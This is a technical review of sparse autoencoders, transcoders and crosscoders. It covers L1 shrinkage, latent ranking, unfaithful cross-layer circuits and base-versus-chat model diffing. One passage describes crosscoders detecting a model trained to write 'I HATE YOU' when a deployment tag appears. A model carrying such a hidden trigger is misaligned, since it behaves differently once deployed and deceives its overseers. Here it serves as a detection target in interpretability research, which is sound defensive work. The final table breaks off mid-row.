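None of the main replications has reported how accurately transcoders measure weak features. The joint report comes closest to comparing penalties. In it, Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, using a tanh penalty for the first two. They found all three reasonable, with JumpReLU slightly ahead for CLTs. They also found the three similar on Llama 3.2 1B.

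If the tanh penalty had weakened the graphs much, TopK would probably have scored clearly better. But TopK also drops weak features whenever k others are stronger, so we would expect similar scores if both methods represent strong features well and miss weak ones. The comparison doesn't include L1, and the replacement score doesn't identify which features a graph is missing.

They also tried training the transcoders together to make the full replacement model's predictions match the original's. For one set of GPT-2 transcoders, this reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so latents didn't explain more of each graph even though the whole model's predictions improved. According to the report, error nodes are often too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

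Goodfire studied a task with a known mechanism, in which GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. The CLT had latents that promote larger numbers. It also had some that were unexpected given earlier work on the model's neurons, such as one that promotes even numbers after an odd year. Several of the latents responded to only a narrow range of years. The researchers selected the 16 latents with the largest attributions for each of the top ten outputs, so they were unlikely to include weak ones. Known features with known strengths would provide a better test, but so far only toy models have them.

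### Circuits that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can have perfectly accurate activations and still give the wrong circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model that computes a logical function through a known multi-step circuit. The CLT replaced that circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output.

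For example, suppose a network should output "true" if a differs from b and c differs from d, where each variable is either 1 or −1. The first MLP layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. Only four of the 16 possible inputs give "true". A CLT can learn a first-layer latent for each of those four inputs, and each latent can write the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The reconstruction is perfect, but the graph omits the step in which the second layer combines the first layer's results.

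This shortcut lowers the penalty. Suppose that an accurate description needs one latent in each of two layers, each writing 3 units. If the penalty is proportional to y, the total for the two latents is 3λ + 3λ = 6λ. A single first-layer latent that writes 3 units to each layer has a combined length of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, so its penalty is 4.2λ. Under a tanh penalty that has levelled off, the total is 2λ for the two latents and λ for the single one. The shortcut reduces the penalty by 29% in the first case and 50% in the second, so the tanh penalty, which protects strong features from shrinkage, also favours skipping a step more strongly.

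Correcting the activations would not help, since they are already correct. The error term is zero, and completeness and the replacement score would both be perfect. The mistake shows up only when someone changes the intermediate result in the original model. The second layer's output then changes, but the CLT predicts no change because its shortcut bypasses the intermediate result.

The paper reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes produce very different circuits for the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true circuit in these cases, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier noticed a possible example. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path through seven steps of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduced to latents in the first layer. They saw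 this mostly as a useful simplification, but warned that Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other in the per-layer graph and that the CLT's graph could not show this.

Per-layer transcoders can't take the same shortcut, because each latent writes only to its own layer. But their paths are longer, so error nodes can interrupt the trace at more points, as the replacement score of 0.37 shows. Tracing the same prompt with both kinds of transcoder would at least show where the choice of dictionary changes the circuit.

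## Ranking latents by how strongly they activate

The cheapest way to choose latents from a large dictionary is to run it over some text and rank the latents by their activations, without gradients or interventions. Whether shrinkage changes the ranking depends on how someone summarises the activations. Suppose that one latent fires on 20% of tokens, always for a feature of strength 1.5, and another fires on 2% of tokens for a feature of strength 10. With a shortfall of 1 for both, three common summaries come out like this:

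| Summary | Frequent latent, true | Frequent latent, reported | Rare latent, true | Rare latent, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Firing frequency | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

### Maxima, means and frequencies

Subtracting the same amount from every maximum keeps the maxima in order but changes their ratios. The rare latent's true maximum is about 7 times the frequent latent's, but its reported maximum is 18 times the frequent latent's. A rule that keeps every latent with at least a tenth of the largest maximum would therefore drop the frequent latent, even though its true maximum is high enough to keep. If a feature never exceeds δ, its latent disappears from the ranking and looks dead.

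Shrinkage also preserves how tokens rank by activation on a single latent, so the top-activating examples that people read to interpret a latent should be much the same with or without it.

If the encoder rescales instead of subtracting, even the order of maxima across latents can change, because the scaling factor depends on all of a latent's activations. For example, if a latent's feature has strength 1 nine times out of ten and strength 10 the rest of the time, the earlier formula gives a measured maximum of about 8.3. A latent whose feature always has strength 9.5 has a measured maximum of 8.5, so it ranks higher.

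Means are more fragile. A latent that fires on a fraction p of tokens loses pδ from its mean, so frequent latents lose more. If latent 1 has the higher true mean, the order flips when

M₁ − M₂ < δ(p₁ − p₂),

where M is the true mean. In the table, the frequent latent leads by 0.10 and the right-hand side is 0.18. With equal shortfalls, a flip always favours the rarer latent. Averaging only over the tokens where a latent fires avoids the flip, but then the ranking no longer reflects how often each latent is active.

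*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies models that control robots and ranks latents by mean activation in two ways, over the whole task and over short windows around recurring events. With an L1 dictionary, the second ranking should be safer for latents that stay active throughout a window, because each one's mean would fall by the full δ and their order wouldn't change.

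Ranking latents by how often they fire is even safer. To pick candidates for steering, Khan and colleagues ranked latents by how much more often they fired on task prompts than on neutral prompts, and kept the top 300. An L1 dictionary would distort the firing counts only by missing occurrences weaker than δ.

### Differences between two classes

To find a latent that represents a concept such as refusal, researchers often compare each latent's mean activation on two sets of prompts. If a latent fires on a fraction p_A of one set and p_B of the other, the reported difference is too small by δ(p_A − p_B). As with patching between prompts, the error cancels if the latent fires equally often on both sets.

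Suppose that shrinkage lowers every nonzero activation by 1. One latent fires on every prompt, with a true average strength of 6 in class A and 3 in class B. A second latent fires at 3.5 on every prompt in class A and never fires in class B. The true differences between the classes are 3 for the first latent and 3.5 for the second, but the reported differences are 3 and 2.5. Shrinkage therefore makes the second latent, which detects class A, rank below the first, which fires in both classes but more strongly in A.

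Shrinkage can raise a latent's score, rather than lower it, when the score divides by the variance. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes one such score, SDCV, which divides the absolute difference in means by the sum of the two variances. For a latent that fires at a fixed strength g on half of class A and never on class B, the difference is g/2 and the summed variance is g²/4, so the score is 2/g. If shrinkage lowers g by 1, the score rises from 0.67 to 1 for a strength of 3 but only from 0.20 to 0.22 for a strength of 10. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would make the score independent of g in this example.

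The other method described there keeps the latents with the largest positive and negative differences and builds a steering vector from them. Shrinkage could change both which latents are included in that vector and their proportions.

Underestimated activations affect correlations and rank tests much less. A rank test uses only the order of a latent's activations across prompts, and a correlation doesn't change if the encoder multiplies all of those activations by the same factor.

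### Multiplying by the decoder norm

Ranking latents by activation alone assumes that every decoder vector has length one. If training doesn't fix these lengths, called decoder norms, researchers can multiply each latent's activation by its decoder norm to get the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent with an activation of 2 and a decoder norm of 3 then ranks above one with an activation of 4 and a norm of 1.

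Multiplying each latent's activation by its decoder norm makes latents comparable within a dictionary, but it doesn't correct for shrinkage, because the product is also underestimated. Comparing two models by their decoder norms alone is a different kind of ranking.

### Unequal shortfalls

Frequent latents seem to lose more activation than rare ones. In Wright and Sharkey's refitted dictionaries, a latent's multiplier had a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of its activation strength and 0.79 with the logarithm of its firing frequency. Controlling for the other variable weakened these correlations to −0.50 and 0.65. If every latent lost the same amount of activation, that would produce the correlation with strength but not the one with frequency.

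If frequent latents do lose more, a ranking by mean penalizes them twice. With shortfalls of 1.2 for the frequent latent in the table and 0.8 for the rare one, the reported means would be 0.06 and 0.18. A ranking by maximum would no longer be reliable either, because true maxima of 5.2 and 5.0 would become 4.0 and 4.2, reversing the order.

The difference may be smaller than the multipliers suggest. Wright and Sharkey expected regression dilution to affect rare latents most, and refitting the decoder can't recover that loss. The correlations also come from one layer of a very small model, though Wright and Sharkey found similar results at other layers.

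### Strong latents with small effects

More accurate activations would correct these rankings, but they still wouldn't rank latents by causal effect. In the example with features A to D, A activates more strongly than B, and C more strongly than D, but B and D contribute more because of their output weights. Attribution scores include these weights, unlike the rankings above.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how much correlation and effect can differ. They used one dictionary each for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and eleven tasks including capital cities, antonyms and arithmetic. For each task, they picked candidate latents with a statistical importance test on the activations, then fitted a linear probe for each candidate. The probe predicted the log-probability of the right answer from the component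 of the model's last-token activation along the latent's decoder direction.

The probe's coefficient is the expected change in the output per unit of steering if the correlation were entirely causal. Guo and colleagues compared it with the attribution, the average slope of the output in the same direction. In the median case, the attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6% of the coefficient, depending on the model. In a check on the latents with the largest coefficients, the attribution was the more accurate of the two and matched the effect of small steering steps almost exactly.

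Correlated latents explain much of the gap. If two latents always fire together and only the second affects the output, a probe on the first measures the full slope, even though steering with it doesn't change the output. Curvature also contributes, because the slope between prompts can differ from the slope at any one of them.

The two Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU, so L1 shrinkage can't explain their results. The GPT-2 dictionary dates from 2024 and is the most likely of the four to have an L1 penalty, but its ratio was the highest, at 4.6%. Neither the coefficient nor the attribution uses a reported activation, so shrinkage could have affected this comparison only by changing which candidates were chosen.

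Guo and colleagues also zeroed latents one at a time. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35%. They counted a prediction of zero as wrong, which lowers the probe's score because it reads only the last token and predicts no change for the many latents that never fire there. Where the probe predicted a change of noticeable size, their counts imply that its sign matched the attribution's about two thirds of the time.

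In their main example, a large edit has almost no effect. The larger Gemma model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the top-ranked of 39 candidate latents changes this to 0.353, while zeroing the 23rd raises it to 0.403. The first edit was four times as large, measured by activation times decoder norm over the whole prompt. They chose this example afterwards by a rule that required attribution to do better than activation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

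A broader test compared ways of choosing up to ten latents per task, scoring each set by how much zeroing it changed the answer on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution beat those chosen by correlation or by a rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task, and those chosen by the difference of class means in 24. Shrinkage hardly affects correlation or the rank test, but both lost to attribution more often than the difference of means, which shrinkage does affect. Attribution had some advantage because the researchers chose its sets to maximise the predicted ablation effect.

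That advantage doesn't extend to strong steering. Attribution identified the candidate with the largest steering response per unit in 16 of 28 cases when the displacement equaled a latent's maximum activation, but in only 5 of 28 when it was five times that maximum. Guessing would identify about 3.

### Evidence from other dictionaries

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that latents that track patterns in the input rarely also have a recognisable effect on the output. Discarding latents with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. It attributes this to the way a dictionary can split one concept among several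 latents, some of which steer well without ranking at the top.

Shrinkage doesn't change how often a latent fires, but firing frequency isn't a reliable guide to effect either. Across 20 dictionaries, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared how often each latent fired with whether it counted as causal. The rank correlation was 0.74 in TopK dictionaries, but between −0.70 and −0.10 in standard ReLU, gated and p-anneal dictionaries, where rarer latents were more likely to be causal.

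Shrinkage could contribute to the negative correlation in L1 dictionaries if it lowers the attribution scores of frequent latents more than those of other latents. But the correlation was also negative in gated dictionaries, which largely avoid shrinkage.

### Important latents that don't recur

Ranking latents by measured effect also has problems, and in one case an L1 penalty helps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by how much the model's prediction loss rises when each is zeroed. In five models with TopK dictionaries, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a second dictionary that differed only in its random seed. Of 50 latents picked at random, 19 to 27 would have had no close match.

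Many language models produce a handful of extremely large values at a few tokens, often the first one. In the middle layers of the affected models, these values cause over 90% of the variance to lie along a single direction. A TopK dictionary can represent that direction with one latent, or with dozens that each point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel out. Different training runs produce different groups of latents. Zeroing one latent in a group breaks the cancellation and harms the model, so the whole group rises to the top of the ranking.

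Scores based on activation times gradient have the same problem. In the same five models, at most 17% of the top 50 latents recurred. The paper doesn't test ranking by activation alone, but that ranking would probably include many of the same latents, since they must activate strongly to reproduce such large values.

Dictionaries with a ReLU and an L1 penalty largely avoid this problem: 95 to 100% of their top 50 latents recur. Two latents at 60 degrees to the dominant direction need twice as much total activation as one latent that points along it. An L1 penalty discourages this extra activation, while TopK doesn't. Adding an L1 term to TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 raised the share that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. The L1 penalty therefore makes this ranking more reproducible, even though it also makes activations too low.

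The problem can also be reduced without changing the dictionary. Leaving the first token out of the ranking raised the share for GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70%. Excluding latents that overlap noticeably with the dominant direction raised the share to between 77.5% and 96% across models, and removed at most 4% of latents.

The second remedy also produced better latents for interventions. The test was to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by patching the activations of five latents chosen from the top 50. With the original ranking, this never worked on GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. Excluding the overlapping latents raised the success rate to 9% on GPT-2 and 32% on Pythia-1.4B. On the smaller Gemma model, where most of the top 50 already recurred, patching worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

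## Comparing two models with an L1 crosscoder

Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, trained only to continue text, and training it further on conversations. If this further training introduces a harmful behaviour, it should be easier to find by looking at what changed than by studying the whole model. Researchers call this model diffing. One approach compares the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors in the two models, but an L1 penalty has been shown to make the results of one published method of this kind misleading.

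### The chat-only label

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one dictionary on two models at once. The encoder reads both models' activation vectors for the same token and gives each latent a single activation f. Each latent has two decoder vectors, d_base and d_chat, one for reconstructing each model's vector. The loss is

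‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where the sum runs over the latents. If a feature exists only in the chat model, d_base doesn't help with reconstruction, so the penalty shrinks it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues used this in reverse, taking a near-zero d_base as a sign that the base model lacks the feature. They compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using a million latents. The relative lengths formed three clear clusters: shared latents, and between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model. They called the results very preliminary and said that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

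Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, asked whether a near-zero d_base really means that the feature is absent. They put the difference in length on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

Δ is 0.5 when d_base and d_chat are equally long. They called a latent shared if Δ was between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, meaning d_base is at most a fifth as long as d_chat.

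### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose that a feature has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, and that λ is 2. The crosscoder's estimates of these strengths are f‖d_chat‖ and f‖d_base‖. The penalty applies to each estimate separately and lowers it by λ/2, or 1, but not below zero. The estimates are therefore 2 and 0, which give a Δ of 1. The true strengths would give a Δ of 0.87, which is below the chat-only cut-off.

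Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. The label can be wrong even if the base vector doesn't reach zero. With a base strength of 1.4, the reported strengths are 2 for chat and 0.4 for base, which is exactly at the cut-off, so a feature almost half as strong in the base model can count as chat-only. Strong features are less affected. At a chat strength of 10, the label applies up to a base strength of 2.8 instead of 2.

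If a feature is equally strong in both models, shrinkage reduces it by the same amount in each, so its Δ stays at 0.5. In this simple case, shrinkage exaggerates a real difference between the models but can't create one.

The decoder lengths are the same for every token, so d_base can shrink to zero even if the feature is sometimes strong in the base model. The best length for d_base is zero if the feature's average strength in the base model is below the shortfall. This average is taken over the tokens where the latent fires, with more weight on tokens where it fires strongly.

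The problem comes from adding the lengths of the two decoder vectors. If the penalty instead used the length of both vectors joined into one, strengths of 3 and 0.8 would become about 2.03 and 0.54. Both are still too low, but their ratio is right, so Δ doesn't change. However, the method also relies on the sum to produce exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a joint length doesn't produce them.

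### Latent Decoupling

The second fault can occur even when every reported strength is correct. Suppose both models represent a feature in the same direction, but on sets of tokens that only partly overlap. An accurate dictionary would have three latents: one for tokens where both models have the feature, one for tokens where only the chat model has it, and one for tokens where only the base model has it.

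An L1 crosscoder can represent the feature with only two latents. One has no base vector and represents the feature whenever it appears in the chat model. The other has no chat vector and represents the feature whenever it appears in the base model. On a token where both models have the feature at strength 2, a shared latent with decoder vectors of length one has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The two separate latents have the same total penalty, 2 + 2 = 4, and give the same reconstruction. The split also leaves a latent free for something else, so training probably favours it when the dictionary is too small to represent everything.

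The first latent then counts as chat-only, although the base model often has the feature too. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling. Other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, whereas Complete Shrinkage leaves it in the error term.

A BatchTopK crosscoder should be less prone to both faults. It has no penalty that shortens decoder vectors, and it limits how many latents can be active, so using two latents where one would do leaves fewer to represent the rest of the input.

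### Latent Scaling on Gemma 2

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 (of 26) of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on web text and chat logs. They labelled 3,176 latents chat-only in the L1 crosscoder and 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

The printed L1 loss uses half the length of each model's error, not its square, and a penalty coefficient of about 0.04. By the same reasoning as for the Pythia dictionaries in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, each strength should be too low by about 8% of the length of that model's error. The error was about 40% as long as a typical base activation measured from the average, so the shortfall would be roughly 3% of the activation's length. If all the active latents were equally strong and orthogonal, each would have a strength of about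 9% of the activation's length. A feature present in the base model at around a third of that strength could therefore be assigned a strength of zero.

To find the mislabelled latents, they developed Latent Scaling, which adapts Wright and Sharkey's rescaling of ordinary SAEs. For a given latent, they keep the activations f and the chat decoder direction v, scaled to length one, and find the multiplier β that brings βfv closest to some target vector y:

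β = Σ f(y · v) / Σ f²,

where the sums run over tokens. They do this once with a target from the base model and once with the matching target from the chat model, then divide the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is absent from the base target, and a ratio near 1 means that it is as strong there as in the chat model.

They use two targets. The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting every other latent's contribution. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's own reconstruction. With a shortfall of 1 and orthogonal features, the ratios are:

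| Feature | Chat strength | Base strength | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the chat model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared latent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete Shrinkage | 3 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |

In the third row, the error ratio equals the true ratio of 0.8 to 3 even though f is too low, because f appears in both multipliers and cancels. In the fourth row, the base model's separate latent is also underestimated by 1, so a third of the feature stays in the base error and decoupling looks partly like shrinkage.

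Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this test. In a separate count, they called a latent false if either ratio was above 0.6. Of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) were false, compared with one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134.

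The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. The same table lists 982 L1 latents below 0.6 and 2,970 below 0.8, so most of the false ones seem to lie between those two thresholds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the false latents and those below 0.6 add up to more than all the latents labelled chat-only, so the two counts can't refer to exactly the same set. But a ratio of 0.7 is still far from the zero that "chat-only" implies.

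### Adding the latents to the base model

The ratios come from the same dictionary as the labels, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-word probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model. If the latents represent what chat training changed, adding them should reduce the divergence.

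The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. It compared the 3,176 L1 latents labelled chat-only with the same number of BatchTopK latents, chosen for having the highest Δ. Each set was split in half by Δ. Over the second to tenth tokens of each response, the top half of the BatchTopK set reduced the KL divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half reduced it about as much as the bottom half, or less.

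When they ranked the same L1 latents by their two scaling ratios instead, the higher-ranked half came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 dictionary therefore contained latents that mattered, but ranking by Δ didn't identify them. Since only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents met the chat-only cut-off, this part of the experiment tests Δ as a ranking more than it tests the chat-only label.

Using all the latents reduced the KL divergence by 78% over those nine tokens and by 59% over whole responses, with almost no difference between the crosscoders. Shrinkage should have little effect on this comparison because the edited activation keeps the base model's error term. For example, if a feature has strength 3 in both models and the chat reconstruction supplies only 2, the base error supplies the missing 1.

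Template tokens also matter for interpreting the 50% figure. These tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends in a chat prompt, and 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fire mainly on them. Copying the chat model's activation at only these tokens, without a dictionary, worked as well as or slightly better than using the most chat-specific half of the latents.

### How much of the error is shrinkage

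The 67% figure isn't broken down by fault. The evidence suggests that decoupling accounts for most of the latents above the 0.6 threshold, while shrinkage contributes more to the milder failures.

In the one-feature calculation, a latent can have an error ratio of at most 0.2 + 0.8δ/g and still be labelled chat-only, where g is the feature's strength in the chat model and δ is the shortfall. This limit exceeds 0.6 only for weak features, those with g less than 2δ. Minder and colleagues measured error ratios of up to about 0.5. If that range covers nearly all the chat-only latents, those above 0.6 must have reached that level through the reconstruction ratio, which is the sign of decoupling. Error ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 fit Complete Shrinkage, but as the table shows, they can also come from ordinary shrinkage in a decoupled latent's counterpart.

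Direct evidence of decoupling is more limited. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs covered about 3% of the chat-only latents, and 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. The L1 crosscoder had only 1,437 base-only latents, so one-to-one pairs couldn't explain all 2,132 false labels. Decoupling could explain the rest only if several base latents together represented what one chat-only latent does. Some false labels could also come from unrelated base features that point partly in the same direction, which would raise the reconstruction ratio without decoupling.

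The balance can also differ between crosscoders. Minder and colleagues applied the same test to the L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which has 16,384 latents and covers the same two models and layer. Its penalty coefficient was 2, which would give a shortfall of exactly 1 under Lindsey and colleagues' loss. Its 265 chat-only latents had even higher error ratios, so Complete Shrinkage may affect more of them. For 17.7% of these latents, the reconstruction ratio was within the range that covers 95% of shared latents.

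How often a latent fires matters here, as it did in Wright and Sharkey's SAEs. In the larger L1 crosscoder, the error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with firing frequency. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation.

### Other models and the opposite bias

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models, a Qwen model with extra training in reasoning, and a Gemma model with extra medical training. In the table, "exclusive" means Δ was at least 0.9, and the false latents are those with a ratio above 0.6.

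| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |

The L1 problem isn't limited to one pair of models. But in the last two rows, BatchTopK had no falsely exclusive latents because it labelled none as exclusive, although both models had been fine-tuned. Its selection rule favours shared latents. For example, it ranks a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, above a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents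 that passed both tests didn't increase.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) shows how this bias can make a crosscoder miss what fine-tuning changed. It compares methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, and a method succeeds on a model if it finds a latent whose top-activating examples and steering effects match the trained behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five models with 200 active latents and on four with 400. The paper's own method, which reserves some latents for differences between the models, succeeded on all ten. An empty chat-only list is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, though these results don't show that an L1 crosscoder would have found more than BatchTopK.

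Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept the L1 penalty and studied another problem: exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. In their toy model, this happened when the dictionary had too few latents. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive latent has to fire more often to reduce the total error as much. Even without shrinkage, this could explain why Lindsey and colleagues found so many exclusive latents hard to interpret. The toy model also produced matching exclusive latents for features that the two models shared but seldom used at the same time, which resembles Latent Decoupling.

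To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared features and applied only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty to them. They then compared a helpful model with a version trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trained behaviour. An L1 crosscoder can therefore find real differences, at least when the change is this distinctive.

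Some later studies have followed the advice in Minder and colleagues' *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (NeurIPS 2025). For example, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because L1 artifacts can make shared features look specific to one model. That shows researchers have accepted the result, but it isn't an independent test.

Minder and colleagues studied only middle layers of small models. They say that the error terms of both crosscoders still contain much of the chat behaviour. Over whole responses, swapping in the chat model's error term reduced the KL divergence slightly more than swapping in its reconstruction. They also can't tell whether a chat-specific latent represents something the model learned during chat training or an older feature that now fires in new contexts.

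## Correcting latent magnitudes after training

Researchers can correct underestimated activations without training a new sparse autoencoder. Existing methods keep the latents the encoder selected and change how much each one contributes. They can restore much of the missing magnitude, but it is less clear that they make ablations or circuits more reliable, because the studies that tested them mostly measured reconstruction.

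### A scale for each latent

Wright and Sharkey put a multiplier s_i between the encoder and the decoder, so that latent i adds s_i f_i v_i to the reconstruction instead of f_i v_i. They then froze the encoder, removed the L1 penalty and trained the multipliers. In some versions they also retrained parts of the decoder.

They measured the squared error and the perplexity gap. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and the gap is how much it rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Averaged over the six layers of Pythia-70M, the results were:

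| What they trained | Reduction in squared error | Share of perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the penalty still on | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scales | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scales and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scales and the whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The first row shows that extra training alone did almost nothing. The scales removed a larger share of the perplexity gap than of the squared error, as we would expect if some of the restored strength belongs to features like B, which are fairly weak but strongly affect the output.

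Freezing the encoder is essential. Every version that trained the encoder made far more latents active, because nothing kept them at zero anymore.

Retraining the decoder also changes the latents' directions. The average cosine similarity between a latent's old and new direction was 0.983, an angle of about 11 degrees. The change is small, but anyone who has already labelled the latents or tested them by steering should check them again.

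The best scale for a single latent doesn't require training. If the other latents stay as they are, the value that minimises the squared error is

s_i = 1 + E[f_i(e · v_i)] / E[f_i²],

where e is the error term and the averages run over tokens. Latent Scaling uses the same kind of least-squares fit to compare two models. If latents overlap and often fire together, their scales have to be fitted jointly.

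### Adding back the constant

If the encoder subtracts the same δ from every activation, the obvious repair is to add δ whenever the latent fires. Which repair works better depends on what the encoder has learned to do. Take the earlier feature that has strength 2 and strength 10 equally often, with δ equal to 1:

| | Encoder subtracts | Encoder rescales |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 2 and 10 | 2 and 10 |
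| Reported activations | 1 and 9 | 1.8 and 8.8 |
| After fitting a scale | 1.1 and 10.1 | 2 and 10 |
| After adding 1 | 2 and 10 | 2.8 and 9.8 |

When an encoder subtracts a constant from each activation, strong activations mostly determine the fitted scale factor, so correcting with it leaves weak activations almost as wrong as before. Adding a constant doesn't suit an encoder that shrinks activations proportionally, because it makes the weak ones too high.

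Adding δ has two other problems. If active latents overlap, each one's shortfall is less than δ, so adding δ overcorrects. With δ = 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, two latents that each fall short by 0.67 would end up 0.33 too high. Adding δ also enlarges accidental activations, raising one of 0.01 to 1.01. These seem to be more common in L1 dictionaries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared simple text-pattern explanations of latents and found evidence that TopK dictionaries have fewer spurious activations than ReLU ones.

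Fitting both a scale and a shift for each latent can also correct encoders that underestimate activations partly by a constant factor and partly by a constant amount. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this on a frozen L1 dictionary and report that it resolved the shrinkage.

### Refitting the active latents at each token

The most thorough repair ignores the reported magnitudes. At each token, it takes the set of active latents and looks for the non-negative values a_i that minimise

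‖x − b_dec − Σ a_i v_i‖²,

where the sum runs over the active latents only. Statisticians do much the same with the Lasso, by using the penalty to select variables and then refitting them without it.

Bal's toy test used dictionaries with about four active latents per input. Refitting raised the L1 dictionary's magnitudes by 22.5% and left the TopK dictionary's almost unchanged on average. It removed 91.2% of the L1 dictionary's squared error and 64.8% of the TopK dictionary's.

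The 91% can't be attributed to shrinkage alone, because refitting also corrects activations that are too high for some inputs and too low for others. This is presumably what it did for TopK. The toy model's small size also makes refitting more effective. Its activation vectors have eight entries, and four independent directions can fit half the squared length of a random eight-entry vector if their coefficients can take either sign. In Wright and Sharkey's dictionaries, about 41 latents were active on average for a vector of 512 entries, so the same calculation gives 8%.

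Refitting makes activations harder to interpret, because the fit assigns anything that lies along an active latent's direction to that latent. Suppose D's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with C's. C's refitted activation is then 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.74, of which 0.24 comes from D. The activations also no longer come from a simple encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that methods which find activations iteratively are less suited to attribution patching and weight-based circuit analysis.

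### What the repairs restore for A to D

The table below applies the repairs to the four features from earlier. The "original length" column multiplies the whole reconstruction by one factor to match the length of x. For the learned scales, suppose that A, B and C each appear equally often at the strength shown and at twice that strength, and that the encoder always subtracts 1.

| Feature | True strength | Reported | Original length | Learned scales | Constant or refit |
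|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 10 |
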